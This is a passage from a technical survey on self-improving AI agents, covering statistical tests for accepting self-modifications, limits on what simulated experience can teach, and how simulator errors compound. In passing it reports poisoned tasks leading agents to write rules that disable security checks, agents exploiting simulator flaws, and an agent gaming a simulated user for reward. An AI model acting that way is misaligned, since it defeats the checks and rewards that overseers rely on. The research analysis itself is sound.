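After 16 clean passes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. A lesson that fails on 10% of such probes would pass all 16 about 19% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence would take 59 clean passes. But FGSE picks probes where failure is especially likely, so a lesson's failure rate should be lower in everyday use than on the probes.

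Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee, but for a stricter rule that uses confidence limits and fresh probes instead of the raw rates in their experiments. Their formula gives an upper limit of about 31% after 16 clean passes, even with a single candidate and the whole 5% error allowance assigned to this one statistic. The stricter rule would need about 160 probes to store a lesson, so it would never have stored one on 16.

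The test for benefit is even weaker, because a single lucky run can produce the required 3% gain. If the agent attempts each of the eight tasks once, and each is scored as solved or unsolved, one extra success is a gain of 12.5%.

A good lesson can also fail by chance. Suppose the agent solves each of the 32 falsification and regression tasks 95% of the time, with or without the lesson. On each task, it has a 4.75% chance of succeeding without the lesson and failing with it. A harmless lesson therefore shows no apparent drop on any of the 32 tasks only about 21% of the time. Where the environment allows it, Tang and colleagues reduce this problem by using the same random seed for both runs.

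Using more probes would help with all of this but require more runs. Testing three candidate lessons on 40 probes each, with and without the lesson, already takes up to 240 runs per episode, and each narrowed lesson needs another 80. The system can save some runs by reusing earlier results from probes run without the lesson, at least until it stores a new lesson, which changes the agent.

Whether an imperfect test is adequate also depends on where the lessons come from. Suppose good lessons fail in 1% of look-alike cases and bad ones in 10%. Then 85% of the good lessons and 19% of the bad ones would pass all sixteen probes. If half of the candidates are good, about 18% of the stored lessons will be bad. If only one candidate in ten is good, perhaps because the candidates came from a poor simulator, that share rises to 66%.

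### How lucky changes get through

The risk of adopting a useless change grows with the number of changes tested. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Reusing the same test tasks makes this worse, because the agent can use its earlier results to propose changes that suit those tasks.

Many self-improving agents use an even looser rule and keep any change that raises their score on a small set of tasks. Suppose an agent that solves 70% of tasks tests a useless change on 40 tasks. If it runs the old and new versions independently, the new one will score higher about 45% of the time. After 30 such tests, the agent will have kept about 13 useless changes.

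*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares this to a scientist who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports whichever looks significant. The experiments used small language models that edited their own prompts to solve school mathematics and science questions. When no real improvement was available, the loose rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points.

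ZayxShawn's alternative treats the test as a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the system ignores any task where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake $E=1$, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old version succeeds. It accepts the change if $E$ reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or ten wins with one loss.

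If the change is useless, wins and losses are equally likely and the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a standard theorem, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore check after every task and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In a test with one real improvement among many useless proposals, this method accepted only the real one in all five runs, while 30% to 42% of the changes that the loose rule accepted were not real improvements.

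But the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. An agent that tests hundreds of changes will still let some lucky ones through.

### Spending an error budget

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the total risk by giving the agent an error budget for its whole lifetime. They replace the proof that the theoretical Gödel machine needs with a statistical test. With a budget of $\delta=0.05$, the $k$-th test may let a useless change through with a probability of at most

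$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

Test $k$ is allowed at most a $\frac{5\%}{k(k+1)}$ chance of accepting a useless or harmful change, which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The chance of ever accepting such a change is at most the sum of these chances. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}$, that sum never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are. This holds even if earlier results influence later proposals, provided the system fixes each candidate before drawing the data for its test and the agent cannot alter the test or the 5% error budget.

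A small training experiment illustrates why changes must be tested on fresh data. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and tried two changes to improve it. The first raised accuracy by 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 points on separate confirmation images, and the system adopted it. The second raised accuracy by 0.43 points on the development images but lowered it by 0.02 points on the confirmation images, and the system rejected it.

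They also ran 2,000 simulated trajectories of a program that adjusted its own numerical settings. With only a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% of the trajectories accepted at least one change that did not help. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. However, a plain 5% test for each change, without a lifetime budget, also accepted no unhelpful changes and needed slightly fewer evaluations. This experiment supports careful testing but not the budget in particular.

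The budget's main drawback is that it makes improvement harder over time. In one calculation, a test with up to 512 observations had a 28.7% chance of detecting a modest improvement at the 5% level. At the level allowed for the tenth attempt, the chance fell to 4.6%.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. Its method, TRUST, allows more risk after each acceptance, because one error among ten accepted changes is a smaller share than one among two. It also requires more evidence when it reuses a test task. The paper compares several rules on two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two recent language models and 30 rounds of changes. The table averages the results over the six combinations of benchmark and model.

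| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes that did not help | Real improvements accepted | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| Lifetime error budget | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

The row for the lifetime budget shows the better of two versions, which accepted only three changes across all its runs. Both versions used more conservative statistics than the betting test in Wu and colleagues' simulations, so the comparison may somewhat understate how well a lifetime budget works.

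The loose rule finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST, although nearly half of the changes it accepted did not help. It accepted about half of the real improvements, which made up for many of its mistakes. Strict testing is therefore easier to justify when a bad change can do lasting damage than when the only goal is a higher average score.

TRUST's guarantee is also looser than its results suggest. It counts a change as bad only if it lowers performance by at least 10 points, and it allows up to 30% of accepted changes to be that bad. A series of smaller losses would not violate it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on this gradual decline in medical software, where it is known as "bio-creep". It did not happen in TRUST's experiments, where the worst decline during a run averaged about 0.05 points.

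Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, show why testing gets harder as an agent improves. A harness is the software, prompts and tools around a language model. Like FGSE, their rule requires enough gain on failed tasks and little change on solved ones. If the agent fails a fraction $Z$ of its tasks, and a change alters its scores on solved tasks by at most $\delta$ on average, then

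$$\text{overall gain}\ \ge\ L-(1-Z)\,\delta,$$

where $L$ is the contribution from failed tasks. For an agent that fails 40% of tasks, with $\delta=0.05$, the failed tasks must contribute more than 3 points to the overall score. An agent that fails only 5% has at most 5 points left to gain, and 4.75 of them have to cover possible losses. Even a measurement error of a quarter of a point then rules out approval. Cai and colleagues suggest measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst, which raises this ceiling but needs more evaluation.

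### Objections to the testing position

The evidence for FGSE comes from a single preprint, and its main comparison mixes methods that run on different language models. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends comparing gains from the same starting harness and keeping separate tasks for searching, validation and final testing. The preprint's comparisons in which all methods use the same model come closer to this standard, but they don't show how much each agent improved from a common starting point.

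FGSE's models are also old. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 2025. Newer models may write more careful lessons, as Anthropic found when Opus 5 recorded confirmed rules where an older model had recorded guesses. But testing is still necessary with newer models. Gao, Qi and Cui used them, and nearly half of the changes that passed the loose rule didn't help.

Testing also cannot produce good ideas. Sengupta (2026) points out in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that an acceptance test only selects among behaviours the underlying model can already produce. Sengupta's system adds search and self-repair to find better candidates. On 52 software problems, these additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another.

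The dependence on verifiers is harder to overcome. FGSE excludes any probe that a verifier cannot score reliably, so it is of little use for lessons about writing a tactful email or choosing a research question. Even within its own benchmarks, Tang and colleagues found that about 2% to 3% of lessons were harmful in mathematics and short programming tasks, where checking is easy, compared with 12% to 13% in tests of long-term memory. Replacing the verifiers with a language model's judgement removed much of the protection against harmful lessons.

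A verifier can also miss harm that it was not designed to detect. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* reports that a few poisoned training tasks can lead an agent to write permanent rules that disable security checks. If the verifier checks only whether the agent completed its task, such a rule could pass every probe.

A lesson that passes its test can still become wrong later, for instance if the registry in the release example changes its rules. Another survey, *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), calls for continual validation of lasting changes because both the tasks and the evaluators can drift. FGSE's monitoring does part of this, but it detects a problem only after the lesson has failed in use.

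Finally, fresh tests need somewhere safe to run. The release agent can't make 240 trial uploads to the public registry, so it needs a practice registry or a simulator, and either may contain the same mistake as the lesson. If a simulated registry wrongly accepts the same version number twice, a lesson that relies on this will pass every test there but fail on the public registry.

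## Can simulated experience tell an agent anything new about the world?

Running a faulty simulated registry a thousand more times won't reveal its mistake. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that simulated episodes can't contain any information about the world beyond what went into the simulator. A theorem supports this conclusion. Critics accept the theorem but question whether its assumptions hold for real simulators, and whether information, as the theorem defines it, is all that an agent needs.

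### The data-processing inequality

Let $W$ be a fact about the world that the agent is unsure of, such as how the registry responds to a repeated version number. Let $D$ be the records of real episodes, and $Y$ the simulated episodes. The mutual information between $W$ and $D$ is

$$I(W;D)=H(W)-H(W\mid D).$$

Here $H(W)$ is the agent's uncertainty about $W$ before it sees the records, measured in bits, and $H(W\mid D)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If it seems equally likely to the agent that the registry accepts or rejects a repeated number, $H(W)$ is 1 bit. A real second upload that shows whether the registry accepts the number provides that 1 bit.

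Now suppose the simulator's builders used only $D$. The world can then influence the simulated episodes only through the records, which mathematicians write as $W\to D\to Y$ and call a Markov chain. The simulator may use random numbers, as long as they have no connection with $W$. The data-processing inequality then holds:

$$I(W;Y)\le I(W;D).$$

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. It splits the information in the real and simulated data together in two ways:

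$$I(W;D,Y)=I(W;D)+I(W;Y\mid D)=I(W;Y)+I(W;D\mid Y).$$

$I(W;Y\mid D)$ measures how much information about the world the simulated episodes add for someone who already has the records. It is zero because $Y$ depends on the world only through $D$. Since $I(W;D\mid Y)$ can't be negative, $I(W;Y)$ can't exceed $I(W;D)$.

For an agent that keeps its records, the more important result of the same equation is $I(W;D,Y)=I(W;D)$. Adding simulated episodes to the records does not change the total information about the world. Training on the simulated episodes might still make the agent better at its job, since the theorem is only about information.

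### Counting the same evidence twice

An agent that ignores this result can become very sure of something it has hardly tested. Suppose the release agent wants to know how often an upload succeeds on the first attempt. It starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, Bayes' rule gives a distribution called $\text{Beta}(a,b)$, with $a=1+s$ and $b=1+f$. Its mean and standard deviation are

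$$\frac{a}{a+b}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}}.$$

Three of the first four real uploads succeed. The agent's belief is then $\text{Beta}(4,2)$, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

The agent uses those four uploads to build a simulator that outputs a success two-thirds of the time. It runs the simulator 96 times and gets 64 successes. If it counts all 96 runs as real uploads, its belief becomes $\text{Beta}(68,34)$. The mean is still 0.67, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.05.

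Then the agent makes 20 more real uploads, and only 8 succeed.

| Evidence so far | Counting real uploads only | Counting simulated uploads as real |
|---|---|---|
| 4 real uploads (and 96 simulated) | 0.67 ± 0.18 | 0.67 ± 0.05 |
| 20 more real uploads, 8 successful | 0.46 ± 0.10 | 0.62 ± 0.04 |

The double-counting agent's estimate has barely changed. If the true rate is 0.4 and later results stay close to it, an agent that counts only real uploads needs about 6 more to bring its estimate within 0.05 of that rate, while the double-counting agent needs about 422 more.

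Given the four real results, the simulator's output is equally probable whatever the registry's true success rate is, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the agent's belief about that rate.

Philosophers of science have argued over whether a computer simulation is a kind of experiment. Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, argues that simulation studies are material experiments in a straightforward sense. On this view, the 96 simulated uploads are a good experiment on the simulator, and 0.05 is about the right margin for the simulator's success rate. The agent's mistake is to apply that margin to the registry. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2009), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, point out that the machine running a simulation has no direct physical interaction with the system under study. The agent therefore needs a separate reason to believe the simulator resembles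 the registry, and its only reason is those four uploads.

Few language-model agents calculate Beta distributions, but a note in memory such as "this upload method worked 67 times out of 100" has the same effect. An agent can avoid the problem by recording whether each episode was executed or simulated and counting the two kinds separately.

Sutton's Dyna avoids it differently, by training its model only on real steps and using simulated steps to update the agent's estimates of which actions are valuable. Repetition can still do harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the model has stored an incorrect transition, the agent may reinforce a wrong value many times.

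### Consequences the agent had not worked out

One reply to the argument is that an agent can have information without having worked out its consequences. Suppose the release agent knows that the registry never accepts the same version number twice and that its own upload script retries after a network timeout. In a simulated run, the connection times out just after the registry has accepted the package. The script retries, the registry rejects the repeated number, and the script reports a failed release although the package is already public. The agent knew both facts before the simulation but had never put them together.

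Mutual information can't register this gain, because it assumes an observer who draws every possible conclusion at no cost. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for learners with limited computing power. They consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

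$$P^*=\arg\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of extra bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. The length of the selected program, $|P^*|$, is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The second term, evaluated for $P^*$, is the part that looks random to such a learner.

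Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the idea with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models learned the task quickly and had little more to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the result was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, and the data had high epiplexity.

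A short program generates all of these rows, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from seeing them once it knew the rule. But running rule 54 gave the learner something new to learn because its computing power was limited.

How much an agent gains from simulated experience depends on what it can calculate for itself. In another experiment with rule 54, a model that could work through the intermediate rows abruptly became the better choice once it had enough computing power, probably because it had learned to run the rule step by step, and the epiplexity then fell. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to a simulator of market crises. A risk model that is given only the simulated histories can learn from them, but there may be little left to learn if it is also given the simulator's code.

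This seems to me a good answer to anyone who thinks the data-processing inequality makes simulated practice pointless.

But epiplexity measures how much structure data contains, and data that misrepresents the world can contain a lot of structure. Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure a model learns from data may be irrelevant to a particular task. If the real registry lets users replace a package within an hour of uploading it, the agent's conclusion about the retry is wrong, even if it ran the simulation carefully.

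Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reconcile the two results in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. When resources are limited, different search methods give access to different parts of the available information, but the inequality still limits the total. Simulation can therefore help an agent extract more of the available information, but it can't add to it.

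The same reasoning applies to text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method in which a language model generates synthetic text from existing data and trains on it, without a stronger model as its teacher. Any improvement must come from better use of information already in the data and the model.

### Knowledge that the simulator has and the agent lacks

The inequality compares the simulated episodes with the data used to build the simulator, which may include much more than the agent has seen. If it does, $I(W;Y\mid D)$ can be greater than zero when $D$ stands for the agent's own records. A language model trained on thousands of complaints about package registries could give the release agent information about an error it has never encountered.

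This probably explains part of the success of Simia-RL and DreamGym, whose simulators drew on a stronger model and on the records of leading web agents. In both cases, somebody had already collected real information about the environment, but it was new to the agent, which could learn from it as a person learns from a manual.

A manual can also be out of date or describe a different product. If the same language model plays both the agent and the environment, both draw on the same data. At most, the agent can gain knowledge that the model uses when it predicts a result but not when it chooses an action.

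### Procedures that models write for themselves

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much a model can gain from writing down what it already knows. It measured whether agents do better on a benchmark of 87 professional tasks when they have "skills", which are folders of instructions and sometimes code. People curated one set of skills, drawing on public repositories and their own expertise. For three of the agents, the researchers also had the model write its own skills in one session and then attempt the task in a fresh one. Programs checked every result, and the table shows the percentage of attempts that passed.

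| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Across all 18 combinations of model and software tested, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. They helped most in natural science, by 28.8 points, and least in mathematics, by 9.7. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that skills help most where the model's training contained little of the relevant know-how. In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from river data. The curated skill named the statistical method that the US Geological Survey uses, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

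The researchers' audit of individual attempts makes it harder to conclude from the self-written skills that a model can't teach itself anything new. In 10 of 12 audited attempts with Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened the skills, so wrong content can't explain those failures. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task.

Some of the self-written skills that agents used contained confident mistakes. One stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres and included code to convert the units, which made the final answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre interpretation too, so this example is not a clear-cut error. The clearest success for self-written skills came from a task where the model had listed the exact components to fix, which it learned by inspecting the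 actual files rather than from its general knowledge.

Other reports also find that hastily self-written skills don't help, but differ on how much harm they do. *SoK* (2026) cites an earlier SkillsBench result in which such skills scored only 1.3 points lower than no skills. In *Skill∞* (2026), self-written skills scored 42.9%, compared with 45.5% without skills and 56.4% with curated ones. The paper's own system, which automatically optimizes skills from a generic starting point, reached 60.7%. A poor first draft therefore doesn't show that a model can't produce a good procedure. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores between papers, because the benchmark's tasks have changed.

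*SkillGenBench* (2026) notes a further limit of SkillsBench, where the model writes its skills after seeing the task and uses them immediately. The result may be different for an agent that builds a library before it knows which tasks are coming.

### A checker from outside

Simulated episodes can also lead to new information if something outside the model judges them. Let $C$ be the checker's verdicts. The agent can then learn up to

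$$I(W;D,C)=I(W;D)+I(W;C\mid D),$$

and the last term is positive if the verdicts depend on the world in a way that the records don't already reveal. Li, Sun and Deng call such a process "information-open". The model's random variations supply candidates, and the checker's choices among them carry the information.

A single pass-or-fail verdict provides at most 1 bit of information, and less if the agent could already guess the result. If the agent is 90% sure that a candidate will pass, the verdict provides 0.47 bits on average. Many verdicts together can provide a lot of information, but only about what the checker tests.

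The checker also has to stay independent of the model it judges. Li, Sun and Deng describe a model that judged whether responses met requirements such as being concise, but had to infer those requirements itself. When they repeatedly trained it on its own earlier verdicts, it accepted fewer responses each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the responses hadn't changed.

### Games, mathematics and computer programs

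In some fields, such as chess, people know the rules completely. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) learned chess using only the rules and games against itself. Finzi and colleagues use it as an example of how much a learner can gain from computation alone. The rules fit on a page, but the finished model contains megabytes of learned strategy.

AlphaZero learned from executed experience, although it is sometimes cited as proof that simulated experience is enough. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a program that applies them correctly is playing real chess, not imitating it. The rules don't specify how a particular opponent plays. AlphaZero could find strong moves without knowing this, but an agent that deals with customers needs to know how customers behave.

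*Absolute Zero* (2025) extends the approach to programming. A language model proposes a small program and an input for it. A code executor runs the program, rejects it if it is invalid or unsafe or gives inconsistent results, and otherwise records the output. The model then practises on three kinds of problem: predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and working out the program from examples. This is executed experience too, because the executor supplies the answers even though the model invents the questions. The "zero" means that the system uses no ready-made training problems, though it starts with a language model that has already learned from a great deal of human text.

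The release agent can use this method on its own version-numbering code, running it on a thousand invented cases and trusting the results. It can't use the method on the public registry, because it doesn't have the registry's code.

### How to settle the question for a given simulator

The first step is to list everything that shaped the simulated episodes apart from the agent's own records, such as other training data, rules written by people who know the system, or an outside checker. If nothing else shaped them, the data-processing inequality implies that the simulator can't provide new evidence, though it can save the agent some thinking.

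If there is something on the list, the agent's developers can measure whether it helps. They need fresh real episodes that neither the agent nor the simulator has learned from. Before each new observation $o_i$, they record the probability that the agent gives it with the simulated episodes, $p_Y(o_i)$, and without them, $p_0(o_i)$. The average gain in bits is

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{p_Y(o_i)}{p_0(o_i)}.$$

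A clearly positive $G$ means the simulated episodes improved the agent's predictions about the real environment. In the upload example, $G$ is about −0.08 bits per upload over the 20 new uploads, because the double counter updated its predictions too slowly.

Even if an agent improves after using simulated experience, the gain could come from the extra computation rather than from new information. To check, developers can have another copy of the agent spend the same amount of extra computing time replaying its real records. If that copy improves just as much, the simulator probably contributed no outside knowledge.

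The fresh episodes should come from the agent's current behaviour, because a simulator can be accurate on its training records but inaccurate in situations the agent now reaches. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a test of this kind for an online battle game in which teams of heroes destroy each other's towers. On the training records, 71% of the world model's predicted tower falls were correct. The researchers then collected 100 real games played by the final agent, which none of the models had trained on. In these games, 29% of the predicted tower falls were correct, and the model predicted 1.79 times as many as there were. Its longer forecasts of heroes' and towers' health were less accurate than assuming no change.

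A world model that had also trained on the agent's recent real games did better on the same test. It got 52% of its predictions right and produced 1.16 times the real number of tower falls. When the agent's play collapsed during training, its kills and deaths in real games tracked its real wins, but none of the measurements taken inside the simulation did.

A much smaller test is enough to check a single rule. To find out whether the registry accepts the same version number twice, the release agent can upload a disposable package, try to upload that version again, and read the reply.

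## How much weight to give a simulator that makes errors

A simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to how far an agent should rely on it, because errors build up over an episode and training can steer the agent towards them.

### How small errors build up

Suppose a simulator gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps. An episode of $n$ steps then has no errors with probability $p^n$. At 95% accuracy per step, about 60% of 10-step episodes and 8% of 50-step episodes have no errors. At 99% accuracy, the figures are about 90% and 61%.

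A simulator's errors depend on one another because it bases each prediction on its own earlier output. If a simulated terminal wrongly shows that the release agent's archive built successfully, it may then show the upload and installation of an archive that shouldn't exist.

*Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) compares two kinds of language model as simulators of text environments. Ordinary models, which write from left to right, passed 96.1% of checks on the simulated state in the first five steps and 89.4% after step 25. Diffusion models, which fill in masked text, fell from 96.8% to 91.7%, so the failure rate more than doubled for both kinds.

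Predictions get worse faster if the simulator also has to guess what other people will do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) covers Diplomacy, a board game in which all players submit their orders at the same time. After five simulated steps, most of the language models almost never predicted the board exactly.

How much weight to give a simulator also depends on the format of its predictions. A simulator can save effort by describing only what an action changes on a web page. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which predictions in this format did well over short horizons but deteriorated fastest over longer ones.

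Still, an episode with errors can be useful. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested a simulator of the text adventure game TextWorld. It matched the game's exact output on only 71% of steps, partly because different wordings can describe the same situation. Even so, actions chosen in the simulator succeeded in the real game 92% as often as actions chosen in the game itself. So $p^n$ gives the chance of a perfect transcript, but most agents don't need one.

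According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), no existing method eliminates compounding error. The realistic goal is a simulator whose errors stay within limits and whose stated uncertainty matches those errors for as many steps as the agent plans ahead.

### Why agents end up relying on the mistakes

Suppose a simulated registry responds correctly to 99% of the commands in the release agent's old logs, but wrongly lets the agent overwrite a published version. Overwriting is the fastest way to fix any faulty release, so the agent earns a reward each time it does this, and reinforcement learning makes it overwrite more often. By the end of training, the agent may depend on overwriting whenever something goes wrong, even though the simulator is wrong about that action despite its 99% accuracy on the old logs.

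Choosing between plans can cause the same problem without any training. Suppose an agent has 100 equally good plans, and the simulator's estimate of each plan's value has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will look about 2.5 better than it is. The estimates are unbiased across all the plans, but the agent picks a plan because its estimate is high, and that is often due to an error. Searching more plans increases the average overestimate, which reaches about 3.9 with 10,000 plans.

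*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes what may be a case of this in agents trained with a language model that plays the user. The researchers changed that model's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary. An agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards, and sooner, than one trained with a more varied user. But its ability to do the tasks got worse, and the researchers concluded that it had learned to phrase questions in ways that drew favourable replies from that model. A more varied simulated user reduced the problem. The researchers tested whether the skills carried over by using GPT-4.1 as a different simulated user, so the test doesn't show how either agent would do with people.

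Simulator errors don't always inflate an agent's score. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues found that agents completed an average of 30% of tasks in the real WebShop but 22% in the simulated one. In other games, the simulator overstated some agents' success, but none of them had trained in it, so they had no chance to learn its weaknesses. An agent that had trained in the simulator could show a much larger gap between simulated and real success.

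### Short branches from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) limits the damage from simulator errors by keeping simulated episodes short. Its method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), descends from Dyna. The agent acts in the real environment and trains several neural networks to predict what happens there. It then picks real states at random from its records, simulates $k$ steps from each with its current policy, and learns from the results. If $k$ is 5, errors can build up over only five steps, even in a task that takes 1,000.

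Janner and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well the new policy will do in the real environment, which simplifies to

$$\eta[\pi]\ \ge\ \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi+k\,\epsilon_{m'}\right).$$

- $\eta[\pi]$ is the policy's expected total reward in the real environment, and $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$ is the total estimated with the simulated branches.
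- $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.
- $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the real data.
- $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the simulator's error per step in the states that the new policy reaches.

The term with $\epsilon_\pi$ accounts for starting from states that the earlier policy reached, since the new policy might reach different ones. This term shrinks as branches get longer, because the new policy chooses the actions for more of the episode. The last term is the simulator's error, which grows in proportion to the length of the branch.

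Adding another step to a branch of length $k$ lowers the first term in the brackets by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ and raises the second by $\epsilon_{m'}$. The extra step therefore improves the guarantee only if

$$\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_{m'}.$$

At $k=0$ this becomes $\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_{m'}$, so the simulator is worth using only if its per-step error is smaller than the change in the policy. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi=0.10$, the best length is 69 steps for a per-step error of 0.05, but only 11 steps for an error of 0.09.

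The guarantee is too loose for these lengths to be practical recommendations. If the largest reward is 1, no policy can earn a discounted total of more than 100, yet at 69 steps in this example, the formula subtracts about 1,690 from the estimate.

The theorem also requires the simulator's error under the new policy, which nobody knows before trying that policy. A stricter version uses the error on the old data, $\epsilon_m$, and assumes the worst about the new states by replacing $\epsilon_{m'}$ with $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$. That sum is always larger than $\epsilon_\pi$, so the best branch length is zero and the agent should never use the simulator. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the error grew as the policy changed. The error grew more slowly when the simulator had trained on more data, and they used this result together with the theorem to justify short branches.

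*When to Trust Your Model* tested MBPO on simulated robots, treating the physics program as the real environment. On a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) did after 3 million. SAC is the same learning algorithm without the simulated data. Giving SAC a similar number of updates per real step helped only slightly, so the gain didn't come just from extra computation.

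On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the branches from 1 step to 15 during training, but one-step branches kept much of the benefit. Branches of 200 steps worked less well, and those of 500 were too inaccurate to learn from. The policy's simulated and real rewards were highly correlated, and the simulators generally underestimated the real reward. This suggests that the agent had little opportunity to exploit the simulators' errors when branches were short.

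*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes a later method that adapts the length of each branch to the simulator's certainty. But shorter branches are not always better. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), robot policies improved as the simulated episodes got longer, at least within the range tested. The robots earned a reward only for completing a task, and the researchers suggest that short episodes often ended before the robots could finish. A release agent rewarded when the package installs correctly would have the same problem with three-step branches.

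### Weighting estimates by their variance

An agent can combine estimates from simulations of several lengths instead of choosing one length. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) does this with a method called STEVE. The method changes the value that an agent learns from a real step, which is normally the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent could also simulate a few more steps, add up their predicted rewards, and use its value estimate for the last simulated state. A longer simulation relies more on the simulator and less on the value estimate.

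STEVE computes this for every length $i$ from 0 to $H$, using several separately trained simulators, reward models and value estimates. Each length gives a set of answers with a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. The agent learns from the weighted average

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{H}\mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=0}^{H}1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

STEVE gives longer simulations little weight if the answers start to disagree after, say, three simulated steps. An earlier method used a fixed length, which people had to tune for each task because it needed 10 steps on one simulated robot and 3 on another. In a toy problem with a noisy simulator, the fixed-length method never settled on an answer, while STEVE reached the correct one about twice as fast as learning without a simulator.

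Buckman and colleagues derive the weights by splitting an estimate's mean squared error into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Variance is the scatter of an estimate around its average, and bias is the distance from that average to the true value. The researchers couldn't find a reliable way to estimate the bias, so they ignored it and weighted the estimates by variance alone.

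### What an unseen bias does to the weights

Suppose an agent has two independent estimates of how much reward a new method will earn. Real episodes give an unbiased estimate of 10 with a variance of 4. A simulator gives 16 with a variance of 1. Weighting by variance gives

$$\frac{10/4+16/1}{1/4+1/1}=14.8.$$

The simulator gets 80% of the weight, because it can run many episodes cheaply and its average is very stable. But suppose it has an unseen bias of 6. Its mean squared error is then $6^2+1=37$, and the better combination is

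$$\frac{10/4+16/37}{1/4+1/37}\approx 10.6.$$

Because the simulator is badly biased, the agent should give it only about 10% of the weight. The expected squared error is then 3.6, slightly better than the 4 from the real episodes alone. The combined estimate of 14.8 gives the simulator too much weight, so its expected squared error is about 24, six times that of the real episodes.

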